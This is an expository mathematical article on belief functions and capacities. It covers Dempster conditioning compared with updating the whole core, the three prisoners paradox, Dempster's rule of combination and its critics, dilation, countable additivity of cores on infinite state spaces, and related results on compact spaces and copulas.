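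### Dempster conditioning

Dempster's rule for learning B moves the mass of each event C to C∩B. It discards the mass of events that have no state in common with B, and rescales the rest to a total of 1. In terms of the capacity,

ν(A‖B) = [ν(A∪Bᶜ) − ν(Bᶜ)] / [1 − ν(Bᶜ)],

and the new plausibility of A is ν̄(A∩B) / ν̄(B). The double bar distinguishes this rule from the first one. It requires only that B be plausible, not that ν(B) be positive, and successive updates commute, because intersecting with one event and then another gives the same result in either order.

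Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1993 that the rule amounts to keeping only the measures in the core that gave B the highest probability, and updating those by Bayes's rule. *Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity of the Core* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) gives a short proof. Every measure in the core divides each mass among the states of its event. The probability the measure gives B is at most the total mass of the events that meet B, with equality exactly when all of that mass goes to states in B. Conditioning a measure that reaches this maximum on B gives a division of the moved masses, and every such division arises in this way.

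In the poll, the measures that give {1, 2} the highest probability are those in which undecided voters avoid candidate 3 whenever they can, as they would have to if candidate 3 withdrew. Dempster conditioning updates only part of the core, so its interval always lies inside the interval from the first rule.

Gilboa and Marinacci compare the measures to experts, and in these terms both rules are extreme. Under the first, each expert updates on B, and the person keeps listening to all of them, even those who thought B nearly impossible. Under the second, the person dismisses every expert except those who gave B the highest probability.

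### The three prisoners

One of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be chosen at random and pardoned, and the other two will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer, who never lies, says "b". Prisoner a reasons that only a or c can be the one pardoned, so a's chance of a pardon has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

The possible states are pairs of a pardoned prisoner and a name: (a, b), (a, c), (b, c) and (c, b). The jailer has a choice only if a is pardoned. The belief function therefore has mass 1/3 on the pair of states {(a, b), (a, c)}, 1/3 on (b, c) and 1/3 on (c, b). If the jailer names b with probability α when there is a choice, the states have the probabilities

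α/3, (1 − α)/3, 1/3 and 1/3,

and the core consists of these measures for all α from 0 to 1. Given the answer "b", the probability that a is pardoned is

(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α / (1 + α).

This probability is 1/3 if the jailer chooses by tossing a fair coin, 0 if the jailer names c whenever possible, and 1/2 if the jailer names b whenever possible. Updating every measure in the core therefore gives the interval from 0 to 1/2.

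Dempster conditioning moves the mass of {(a, b), (a, c)} to (a, b) and discards the mass of (b, c). The states (a, b) and (c, b) are left with equal masses, so the answer is exactly 1/2. The probability of hearing "b" was (1 + α)/3, and the rule keeps only the measure that maximizes it, which has α = 1. Using the rule therefore amounts to assuming that the jailer names b whenever possible. Nothing in the story supports this assumption, and if the jailer had said "c", using the rule would have amounted to the opposite assumption.

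Pearl calls this the mystery of the vanished interval. If an event A has an exact probability under a belief function, no mass lies on an event with states both in A and outside it. Dempster conditioning on B moves masses into B, which can't change that, so A always has an exact probability afterwards too. The pardon had an exact probability before the jailer spoke, so it must also have one afterwards.

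### What would have happened otherwise

The rules also differ in the payoff assumed outside B. Suppose a bet pays 1 on A∩B, 0 on the rest of B and y outside B. As Pires explains, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive conditional preferences by setting y equal to the best possible outcome, so that the person is disappointed that B happened. Here that means y = 1, and the Choquet integral of the bet is ν(A∪Bᶜ). Rescaling it so that paying 0 throughout B is worth 0 and paying 1 throughout B is worth 1 gives Dempster's formula. With y = 0, the same procedure gives ν(A∩B)/ν(B), a third way to update a capacity.

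Pires sets y to the value of the bet once B has happened. The axiom is that if a person who has learned B is indifferent between an act and a sure amount y, then, before learning anything, the person should also be indifferent between y and an act that pays as the original does in B and y elsewhere. For the bet on A, this means

(1 − y) ν(A∩B) + y ν(A∪Bᶜ) = y,

and solving for y gives the closed formula for updating the whole core. Pires proves that a person who maximises the minimum expected utility satisfies the axiom exactly when they update every measure, provided that every measure gives B a positive probability. The argument for the rule is that a cautious person should not reject a measure without being sure that it is wrong.

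The choice of y also affects optimism. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey compare the three rules for the capacities αP(A) + β, which come from weighting an act's expected utility, best outcome and worst outcome. Dempster conditioning leaves no weight on the best outcome, while the rule with y = 0 leaves none on the worst. Only the formula for the whole core preserves the ratio between the weights on the best and worst outcomes.

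A person can also update using a set of measures between the whole core and its most likely members. In *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019), the person shrinks the core part of the way towards the measures that made B most probable, then applies Bayes's rule. Shrinking the prisoners' core halfway leaves α between 1/2 and 1, so the chance of a pardon is between 1/3 and 1/2.

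Both extreme rules have trouble with complete ignorance. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and we draw a ball, replace it and draw again. If the first ball is black, updating every measure leaves the probability of a second black ball anywhere between 0 and 1, because the set still includes proportions very close to 0. Keeping only the measure that made the first draw most likely gives a probability of 1, because that measure describes an all-black urn. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes a rule that includes both extremes as special cases and is meant to avoid these problems. Under this rule, a person keeps the conditional beliefs they are more confident in and gives up only those they are less confident in.

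### Combining two sources

Dempster conditioning is a special case of a more general operation, Dempster's rule of combination, in which the second source need not be certain. Let two sources have mass functions m₁ and m₂. Their combination gives each non-empty event C the mass

m(C) = Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) / (1 − k), summing over the events A and B with A∩B = C,

where k is the sum of the products m₁(A) m₂(B) for events with no state in common. We can think of drawing one event from each source independently and concluding that the state is in both. If the two events contradict each other, we discard the draw, and k is the probability of this. If the second source puts mass 1 on B, the result is Dempster conditioning on B.

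The rule differs from intersecting the two sources' cores. Intersection would impose both sets of bounds, which is how we would combine the sources if masses only expressed bounds on an unknown probability. An example with two states shows the difference. Let the first source put 0.5 on state 1 and 0.5 on Ω, so that its core is p₁ ≥ 0.5, where p₁ is the probability of state 1.

If the second source has the same masses, three of the four equally likely draws establish state 1, and the fourth gives Ω from both sources. The combined masses are 0.75 on state 1 and 0.25 on Ω, so p₁ ≥ 0.75. But the two sources have identical cores, whose intersection is still p₁ ≥ 0.5.

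If the second source puts its 0.5 on state 2 instead, one of the four draws is contradictory. Of the other three, one establishes state 1, one establishes state 2 and one gives no information, each with mass 1/3 after rescaling, so p₁ lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The cores of the two sources, p₁ ≥ 0.5 and p₁ ≤ 0.5, however, intersect only at p₁ = 1/2.

We could also try combining the measures in the two cores pair by pair. For two additive measures, Dempster's rule multiplies the probabilities of each state and rescales the products. Applying this to every measure in one core and every measure in the other, wherever the products are not all zero, gives a third set of answers:

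| Second source puts 0.5 on | Dempster's rule | Intersection of the cores | All pairs of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| state 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| state 2 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |

The rule gives a narrower interval than the intersection in the top row and a wider one in the bottom row. If each source in the bottom row had put 0.6 on its state, the cores would not intersect, but the rule would still give the interval from 0.375 to 0.625.

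### Bounds or strength of evidence

Critics have mostly taken results like these as reasons to reject the rule. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) objects that when two sources agree on how biased a coin is, the rule gives a stronger bias than either source does. For example, if each source gives heads a probability of exactly 1/4, the combined probability is 1/10. It adds that ordinary probability theory has no standard way of combining two distributions on the same outcomes, and that we should therefore be sceptical of one for belief functions.

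Combining sources that conflict also causes trouble. *Is Shafer General Bayes?* (2013) repeats an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One source gives 0.99 to A and 0.01 to B, and another gives 0.99 to C and 0.01 to B, where A, B and C exclude each other. The combination assigns 1 to B, which both sources rated very unlikely. This result depends on treating both sources as completely reliable. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being worthless, we multiply its masses by 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on Ω. The combination then gives about 0.47 each to A and C and only about 0.01 to B.

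Pearl's main objection is that Dempster conditioning can violate a principle of rational choice, which he calls the sandwich principle. If either of two answers would lead a person to believe something to at least a given degree, they should already believe it to at least that degree. The prisoner's belief violates this principle because it is 1/3 before the jailer speaks and 1/2 after either answer. By Walley's test for betting prices, this leads to a sure loss over time. The prisoner would sell for 1/3 today a ticket that pays 1 if he is pardoned, and buy it back for 1/2 tomorrow, whatever the jailer said.

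Updating the whole core does not have this fault. If every measure in the core gives A a probability of at least p both given B and given Bᶜ, then every measure gives A a probability of at least p overall. Pearl still finds the rule incomplete, because it does not specify how to learn from uncertain evidence. One natural extension is to average the results of updating on each possible event, but evidence split equally between A and its complement would then give A a belief of 1/2, whatever the person believed before.

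Halpern and Fagin explained the difficulties by separating two uses of belief functions. A belief function can be a generalised probability, which it makes sense to update, or it can represent evidence, which it makes sense to combine with other evidence. They conclude, in a passage quoted in *Evidential Reasoning in a Categorial Perspective* (2013), that "updating and combining are different processes". The paradoxes come from applying the rule for combining evidence to a belief function that we interpret as a generalised probability.

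Shafer similarly replied that degrees of belief are not bounds on an unknown probability, so a mismatch with the core does not refute anything. *Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) contrasts Bayesian arguments, which use a probability model for the answer to a question, with belief-function arguments, which use one for the evidence. Dempster's rule then amounts to forming a product measure for independent items of evidence and conditioning it on what is possible.

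On this view, the two-state examples involve two independent witnesses, each reliable with probability 1/2, and a reliable witness is always right. If both report state 1, the probability that at least one is reliable is 0.75, and in that case state 1 is proved. If one reports state 1 and the other state 2, they can't both be reliable. The three remaining possibilities are equally likely, which gives the masses of 1/3. There is no reason to expect the same numbers from intersecting two ranges for the probability of state 1.

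But the probability of state 1 can be below 0.75 in a full model. Suppose state 1 had a probability of 0.1 beforehand, and unreliable witnesses always report state 1. Two reports of state 1 are then certain if the state is 1, and have probability 1/4 if it is 2. Bayes's rule gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/4), or about 0.31. Because state 1 was unlikely beforehand, the reports themselves are a reason to doubt the witnesses. Dempster's rule leaves each witness's reliability at 1/2 unless the reports contradict each other. It therefore measures how far the evidence proves state 1 under that judgement about reliability, not how probable state 1 is.

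In the three prisoners problem, the defence of Dempster's rule has to rely on independence. *Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* restricts the rule to independent items of evidence and notes that belief functions can also come from models of dependent evidence. The jailer's answer depends on who received the pardon, so applying the rule is arguably a modelling mistake. This defence seems right, but it means that we cannot determine from the masses alone whether the rule applies.

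Pearl gives another example, in which there is no contradictory evidence to discard. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter tosses a fair coin to guess which. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. With masses of 1/2 on heads and 1/2 on tails, and nothing known about the sandwich, the belief that Paul wins is 0, because neither result of the toss proves that he does. Once Paul learns which sandwich Mary made, the belief becomes 1/2, whether it is ham or turkey. The initial value of 0 is correct as a measure of proof but a poor guide to betting, since a fair coin that is independent of the sandwich gives Paul an even chance from the start. The core does not reflect this independence because it includes measures under which the coin and the sandwich are dependent.

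Shafer's reading does not change the mathematics of a single belief function. The core still contains every measure obtained by dividing the masses among states, and the Choquet integral is still the lower expectation over the core, which we can interpret as the average payoff that the evidence guarantees. However, the measures in the core are no longer candidates for the true probability, so new evidence need not work by eliminating some of them. Dempster conditioning does work this way, but combination in general does not.

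Belief functions with cores of very different sizes can have the same effect on an additive prior. Pearl points out that when we combine a belief function with such a prior, the result depends only on the plausibilities of single states, which act as likelihoods. A source that gives each of three states a probability of exactly 1/3 and a source that gives no information both assign equal plausibilities to the three states. Both therefore leave every additive prior unchanged, although the first has a single probability measure in its core and the second has all of them.

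### Dilation

Updating the whole core can make a probability less precise no matter which outcome is observed, an awkward effect called dilation. Before the jailer speaks, prisoner a's chance of a pardon is exactly 1/3. After the jailer says "b", it is anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and by symmetry the same is true after "c". *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) studies dilation for belief functions and other imprecise probabilities, together with sure loss and the opposite effect, contraction.

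The two fair coins that may be linked in an unknown way give a more extreme case. Before we see the first coin, the second has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads. Once we see the first coin, however it lands, the probability for the second is anywhere from 0 to 1, because the coins might always agree or always disagree. Dempster's formula gives the same interval here. Every measure in the core gives heads on the first coin a probability of 1/2, so none makes the observation more likely than another does.

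Dilation cannot occur with a belief function if events A and B both have exact probabilities. Every event with positive mass then lies wholly inside or wholly outside A, and the same holds for B. The probabilities of A∩B and of A given B are therefore exact too. In the prisoners' case, dilation is possible because the probability that the jailer says "b" is known only to lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

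Dilation can make information unwelcome. If prisoner a judges bets by their worst-case expected value, a ticket that pays 1 if a is pardoned is worth 1/3 before the jailer speaks and nothing afterwards. Someone who had to decide about the ticket after the jailer's answer might pay not to hear it. A person with a single probability measure never has a reason to do so in a problem like this.

The interval widens because the jailer's habits, which were always unknown, mattered to the chance of a pardon only once there was an answer to interpret. The interval from 0 to 1/2 shows how much the meaning of the answer depends on those habits. This makes dilation easier to accept as a description of evidence, but it remains a problem for choice.

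Updating the whole set of measures and updating only its most likely members give the same result if the initial set is rectangular. Gilboa and Marinacci describe this condition, due to Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, under which any probabilities for the possible answers can be combined with any of the updated measures. The prisoners' core is not rectangular, because the same α determines both the probability of the answer "b" and the chance of a pardon after it. To make the set rectangular, we would have to let the chance of a pardon vary separately from 0 to 1/2 after each answer. The chance of a pardon before any answer would then also range from 0 to 1/2, so the prisoner would have to give up the only probability in the story that was known exactly.

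## Infinite state spaces

The sum rule for two disjoint events implies the same rule for any finite number of them, but not for an infinite sequence. A probability measure that also obeys the rule for infinite sequences of disjoint events is called countably additive. Probability theory usually assumes this property, but when there are infinitely many states, a finitely additive measure may lack it. The core can contain both kinds of measure because its definition requires only finite additivity.

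### A core without countably additive measures

Let the states be the natural numbers, and let ν(A) be 1 if A leaves out only finitely many numbers and 0 otherwise. Marinacci and Montrucchio use this example, due to Yakar Kannai, to show that a core can be non-empty yet contain no countably additive measure.

Suppose p is in the core. For each n, the event "any number except n" has weight 1, so p gives n probability 0. If p were countably additive, the natural numbers together would have probability 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0 instead of 1.

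We can find a finitely additive member of the core using an ultrafilter, which is a family of events that contains exactly one of A and Aᶜ for every event A, contains every event that includes one of its members, and contains the intersection of any two of its members. By the axiom of choice, some ultrafilter contains every event of weight 1. We give probability 1 to the events in it and 0 to the others. Two disjoint events can't both be in the ultrafilter, so the sum rule holds for pairs of disjoint events.

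Total monotonicity, the strongest condition for finitely many states, does not help here. Kannai's capacity is supermodular, because the intersection of two events that each leave out finitely many numbers also leaves out finitely many. It is therefore totally monotone, as is every supermodular capacity that takes only the values 0 and 1. But its mass of 1 cannot be put on any event, because no non-empty event lies inside every event of weight 1.

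This capacity's Choquet integral is the limit inferior of the payoffs, the lowest value they keep returning to or approaching as n grows. A bet that pays 1/n in state n pays a positive amount in every state, but its Choquet integral is 0, and so is its expected value under every measure in the core.

### Schmeidler's extension of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The condition for a non-empty core stays the same if we allow finitely additive measures. Schmeidler proved that the core of a capacity on an infinite state space is non-empty if and only if the capacity satisfies the inequality of every balanced collection of finitely many events. Marinacci and Montrucchio prove this by reducing it to the finite theorem:

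1. Take a finite family of events that is closed under unions and complements. It divides Ω into finitely many blocks. Treating the blocks as states, the finite theorem gives a function that is additive on the family and lies between ν and its conjugate ν̄.
2. Consider all functions from events to numbers between 0 and 1 that lie between ν and ν̄ and are additive on this family. They form a non-empty set, and the set is closed because limits preserve the sum rule for two events.
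3. Any finite number of such families fit inside one larger finite family, so their sets of functions have a member in common.
4. By Tychonoff's theorem, the space of all functions from events to numbers between 0 and 1 is compact. In a compact space, if any finite number of a collection of closed sets have a common member, then all of them do. The common member here is additive on every finite family, and therefore on all events.

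The last step can lose countable additivity, because that property involves infinitely many events and limits need not preserve it. In Kannai's example, each finite family of events divides the numbers into finitely many blocks, at least one of them infinite. Any event of weight 1 in the family must contain that whole block, so a measure that puts probability 1 on a single number in the block satisfies every bound in the family. But as we add events to the family, the number has to be larger and larger, and no single number works for all the families.

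The core is compact in the same sense. Therefore, for each event, some measure in the core attains the smallest probability that the core allows, and the definition of exactness needs no change.

### When every measure in the core is countably additive

From here on, the union of any sequence of events is also an event. A capacity ν is continuous at Ω if ν(Aₙ) tends to 1 whenever the events A₁ ⊂ A₂ ⊂ … have union Ω. An additive measure is continuous at Ω exactly when it is countably additive. If ν is continuous at Ω, every p in its core is countably additive, because p(Aₙ) lies between ν(Aₙ) and 1.

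The converse fails. Let λ be Lebesgue measure on [0, 1], which gives each interval its length, and let ν(A) = h(λ(A)), where

h(x) = x for x ≤ 1/2, h(x) = 1/2 for 1/2 < x < 1, and h(1) = 1.

This capacity is not continuous at Ω, since the intervals [0, 1 − 1/n] have weight 1/2 for every n ≥ 2. Its core nevertheless contains only λ. Any event A can be divided into pieces of measure at most 1/2, and a measure p in the core gives each piece at least its Lebesgue measure, so p(A) ≥ λ(A). The same holds for Aᶜ, so p(A) = λ(A).

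The problem is that ν is not exact. It gives an event of Lebesgue measure 3/4 a weight of 1/2, although the only measure in the core gives that event 3/4. The discontinuity is in the difference between ν and its envelope ν₊, since ν₊ equals λ, which is continuous.

For exact capacities there is no such slack. Schmeidler proved in *Cores of exact games. I* that the following conditions on an exact capacity are equivalent:

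- ν is continuous at Ω;
- ν is continuous at every event, along both increasing and decreasing sequences;
- every measure in the core is countably additive;
- the core contains a countably additive measure λ such that, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 for which λ(A) < δ implies p(A) < ε for all p in the core.

The last condition makes every measure in the core absolutely continuous with respect to λ, so we can describe the core as a set of densities. For example, if ν(A) = λ(A)² on [0, 1], where λ is again Lebesgue measure, then every measure in the core gives A at most 1 − (1 − λ(A))² ≤ 2λ(A). We can therefore choose δ = ε/2, and each density is at most 2 almost everywhere.

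Conversely, suppose every measure p in the core is countably additive, and let the events Aₙ grow to fill Ω. Then p(Aₙ) rises to 1 for each p. Since the core is compact and p(Aₙ) is continuous in p, the convergence is uniform by Dini's theorem, so the minimum of p(Aₙ) over the core also tends to 1. If ν is exact, this minimum is ν(Aₙ), so ν(Aₙ) tends to 1. In the example with h, the minimum is λ(Aₙ), which can be larger than ν(Aₙ).

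Continuity at Ω implies continuity everywhere for a simpler reason. Truong, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lusin and pseudo-Lusin theorems for monotone measures*, derive it from an inequality that every lower envelope satisfies:

ν(A) + ν(B) ≤ 1 + ν(A∩B).

Suppose that the events Aₙ increase to A, and let Bₙ = Aₙ∪Aᶜ. Then A∩Bₙ = Aₙ, so ν(Aₙ) ≥ ν(A) − [1 − ν(Bₙ)]. As n grows, Bₙ increases to Ω and 1 − ν(Bₙ) tends to 0. A similar choice of Bₙ works for decreasing sequences.

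The relevant continuity condition concerns sequences of events that increase to Ω. Truong and colleagues give an example of a capacity ν on [0, 1] that is continuous along every decreasing sequence. It assigns 1 to every event that contains the intersection of countably many dense open sets, and 0 to every other event. It is supermodular, but its core contains no countably additive measure. For any countably additive probability measure p, there is a dense sequence of states that each have probability 0. For every k, some open set contains the whole sequence and has probability below 1/k. These open sets are dense, so ν assigns 1 to their intersection, but p assigns it 0, so p is not in the core.

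### What continuity rules out

Continuity restricts what a person can believe, though it is often treated as a technical convenience. The capacity that gives 1 to Ω and 0 to every other event represents complete ignorance, and its core contains all probability measures. With infinitely many states, it is not continuous at Ω. On the natural numbers, a continuous capacity must give some finite set at least 0.99, so the person must be nearly certain of an upper limit. On [0, 1], the core of the complete-ignorance capacity includes a point mass at each state, so a measure λ like the one in Schmeidler's theorem would have to give every state a positive probability, which is impossible with uncountably many states.

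Assuming too little continuity has also led to a false theorem. Lusin's theorem states that, for a countably additive measure on a suitable space, any measurable function is continuous when restricted to some compact set of probability at least 1 − ε. Castaldo and Marinacci published a version for supermodular capacities with a weaker continuity condition, which Wiesel later refuted. Complete ignorance on [0, 1] satisfies their condition, but it gives weight above 0 only to the whole interval, where a function with a jump is not continuous, so the conclusion fails. Truong and colleagues prove that, on complete separable metric spaces, the conclusion holds for a supermodular capacity exactly when the capacity is continuous along all increasing sequences of events.

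The original proof used the lemma that the countably additive measures in a core form a compact set, which is also not always true. Under complete ignorance about a natural number, the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … all belong to the core, but no countably additive measure is a limit of them.

### Bounded payoff functions

On an infinite state space, a capacity is still supermodular exactly when the Choquet integral of every bounded measurable payoff function f equals the minimum expected value of f over the core, provided that we allow finitely additive measures in the core. We have to compute the integral as an area over all payoff levels because we can no longer list the states in order of payoff.

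Without a list of states, there are no marginal vectors. Marinacci and Montrucchio replace them with a measure in the core that agrees with ν on every event in a chain, which may be infinite. As before, such a measure exists for any finite part of the chain. By compactness, one also exists for the entire chain, and we can choose it to be an extreme point of the core. If the chain consists of the events {f ≥ t}, the expected value of f under this measure equals its Choquet integral.

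That measure may be only finitely additive. Under complete ignorance about a natural number, the Choquet integral of a payoff function is its infimum, so a payoff of 1/n in state n has integral 0. Every countably additive measure gives this payoff a positive expected value, which can be arbitrarily small. With only countably additive measures, the lower expectation therefore still equals the integral, but no measure attains it. If ν is continuous at Ω as well as supermodular, a countably additive measure always attains the integral.

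### Robust tests

Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, used such sets to test one approximately known distribution against another. For instance, a statistician may believe that a share 1 − ε of the data follows a distribution P and know nothing about the rest. The lower envelope of the possible distributions is supermodular and gives (1 − ε)P(A) to every event A except Ω. Huber and Strassen showed that if both hypotheses are sets of this general kind, the test with the best worst-case performance is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between two fixed distributions, one from each set. They also found that supermodularity is necessary in a certain sense, and *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests* (1988) proves a converse for weakly compact sets of measures on complete separable metric spaces.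 Contamination on the whole real line needs a separate argument because the unknown share ε can move off to infinity, so the set is not compact.

### Compact state spaces

Another way to obtain countably additive measures is to restrict the state space and the events on which we set bounds. Radul (2023), in *Balanced capacities*, works with compact spaces, such as a closed interval, and defines a capacity by its values on closed sets. The capacity must be upper semicontinuous, which means that enlarging a closed set slightly raises its weight only slightly. The core consists of the countably additive regular measures that give every closed set at least its weight. (A measure is regular if closed sets inside an event, and open sets around it, approximate its probability.)

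Complete ignorance on [0, 1] is upper semicontinuous, so this approach allows it. Radul proves that the core is non-empty if and only if

Σ λ(A) ν(A) ≤ 1

for all finite families of closed sets with non-negative weights such that the weights of the sets containing any given state sum to at most 1. The sum can't always be exactly 1, as it was before, because closed sets are harder to fit together. An interval, for example, is not a union of two disjoint non-empty closed sets.

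The proof is in the preprint version of *On balanced capacities* (Radul, 2021). It values each non-negative continuous payoff function at the highest total price of bets on closed sets that together never pay more than the function does. This is Lehrer's concave integral with closed events. Balancedness ensures that a sure payoff of 1 has value 1. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is then a linear valuation that is at least as high for every non-negative continuous function and still gives the sure payoff of 1 the value 1. Because the space is compact, the Riesz representation theorem shows that this linear valuation is the expected value under a countably additive regular measure, which is in the core.

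The theorem does not cover Kannai's example, because the natural numbers are not compact. We can make them compact by adding a state ∞ as their limit. The sets that contain ∞ and all but finitely many numbers are closed and shrink to {∞}. If each has weight 1, upper semicontinuity gives {∞} weight 1 too. The core then has a single member, the point mass at ∞, which is countably additive but puts all its probability on a state missing from the original space.

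Averaging probability measures always gives a probability measure, but when beliefs come in two stages, a balanced capacity over balanced capacities can reduce to an unbalanced one. Radul's example has six states and the events {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 6}. If three of these events have weight 2/3, and other events have no more weight than monotonicity requires, the capacity is balanced. If all four have weight 2/3, it is unbalanced. Each state belongs to two of the four events, so balancedness requires half the sum of their weights to be at most 1, but ½ × 4 × 2/3 = 4/3. Radul constructs a balanced capacity over balanced capacities that reduces to this unbalanced one.

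### Bounds that no measure attains

Radul has since studied exactness on compact spaces. There, the infimum of a closed set's probability over the core may not be attained, because probability just outside the set can move into it in the limit. A capacity is therefore called exact if it is the lower envelope of its core, and strongly exact if, in addition, for each closed set some measure in the core attains the infimum. Supermodular capacities are both exact and strongly exact. Radul left open whether every exact capacity is strongly exact.

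Copulas provide a counterexample. A copula is a probability measure on pairs (x, y) in the unit square under which x and y are each uniformly distributed. *The upper copula capacity* (2026) studies the largest and smallest probabilities that copulas give to events. It finds that for every closed set, some copula attains the largest probability, but that this is not true for every event. Let ν(F) be the smallest probability of a closed set F over all copulas. The capacity ν is upper semicontinuous because it is an infimum of regular measures.

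The capacity's core contains only copulas. Every copula gives the strip a ≤ x ≤ b probability b − a, so every measure in the core gives it at least b − a. Applying this bound to the strips on both sides of any value of x shows that x is uniformly distributed, and the same argument works for y. The capacity is therefore the lower envelope of its core, which makes it exact.

Let F be the closed set where x ≥ y. If we set y = x + ε, and subtract 1 whenever the result exceeds 1, we get a copula that gives F probability ε. Hence ν(F) = 0. But no copula gives F probability 0, because y would then be greater than x with certainty, which is impossible when both have mean 1/2. So ν is exact but not strongly exact. Therefore ν is not supermodular, which agrees with the finding in *The upper copula capacity* that the conjugate of ν is not submodular.

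A finitely additive measure does attain the bound. As ε shrinks to 0, the copulas in this example have a finitely additive limit that gives F probability 0. The limit gives probability 1 to the strip x < y < x + δ for every δ > 0, although no point of the square lies in all of these strips.
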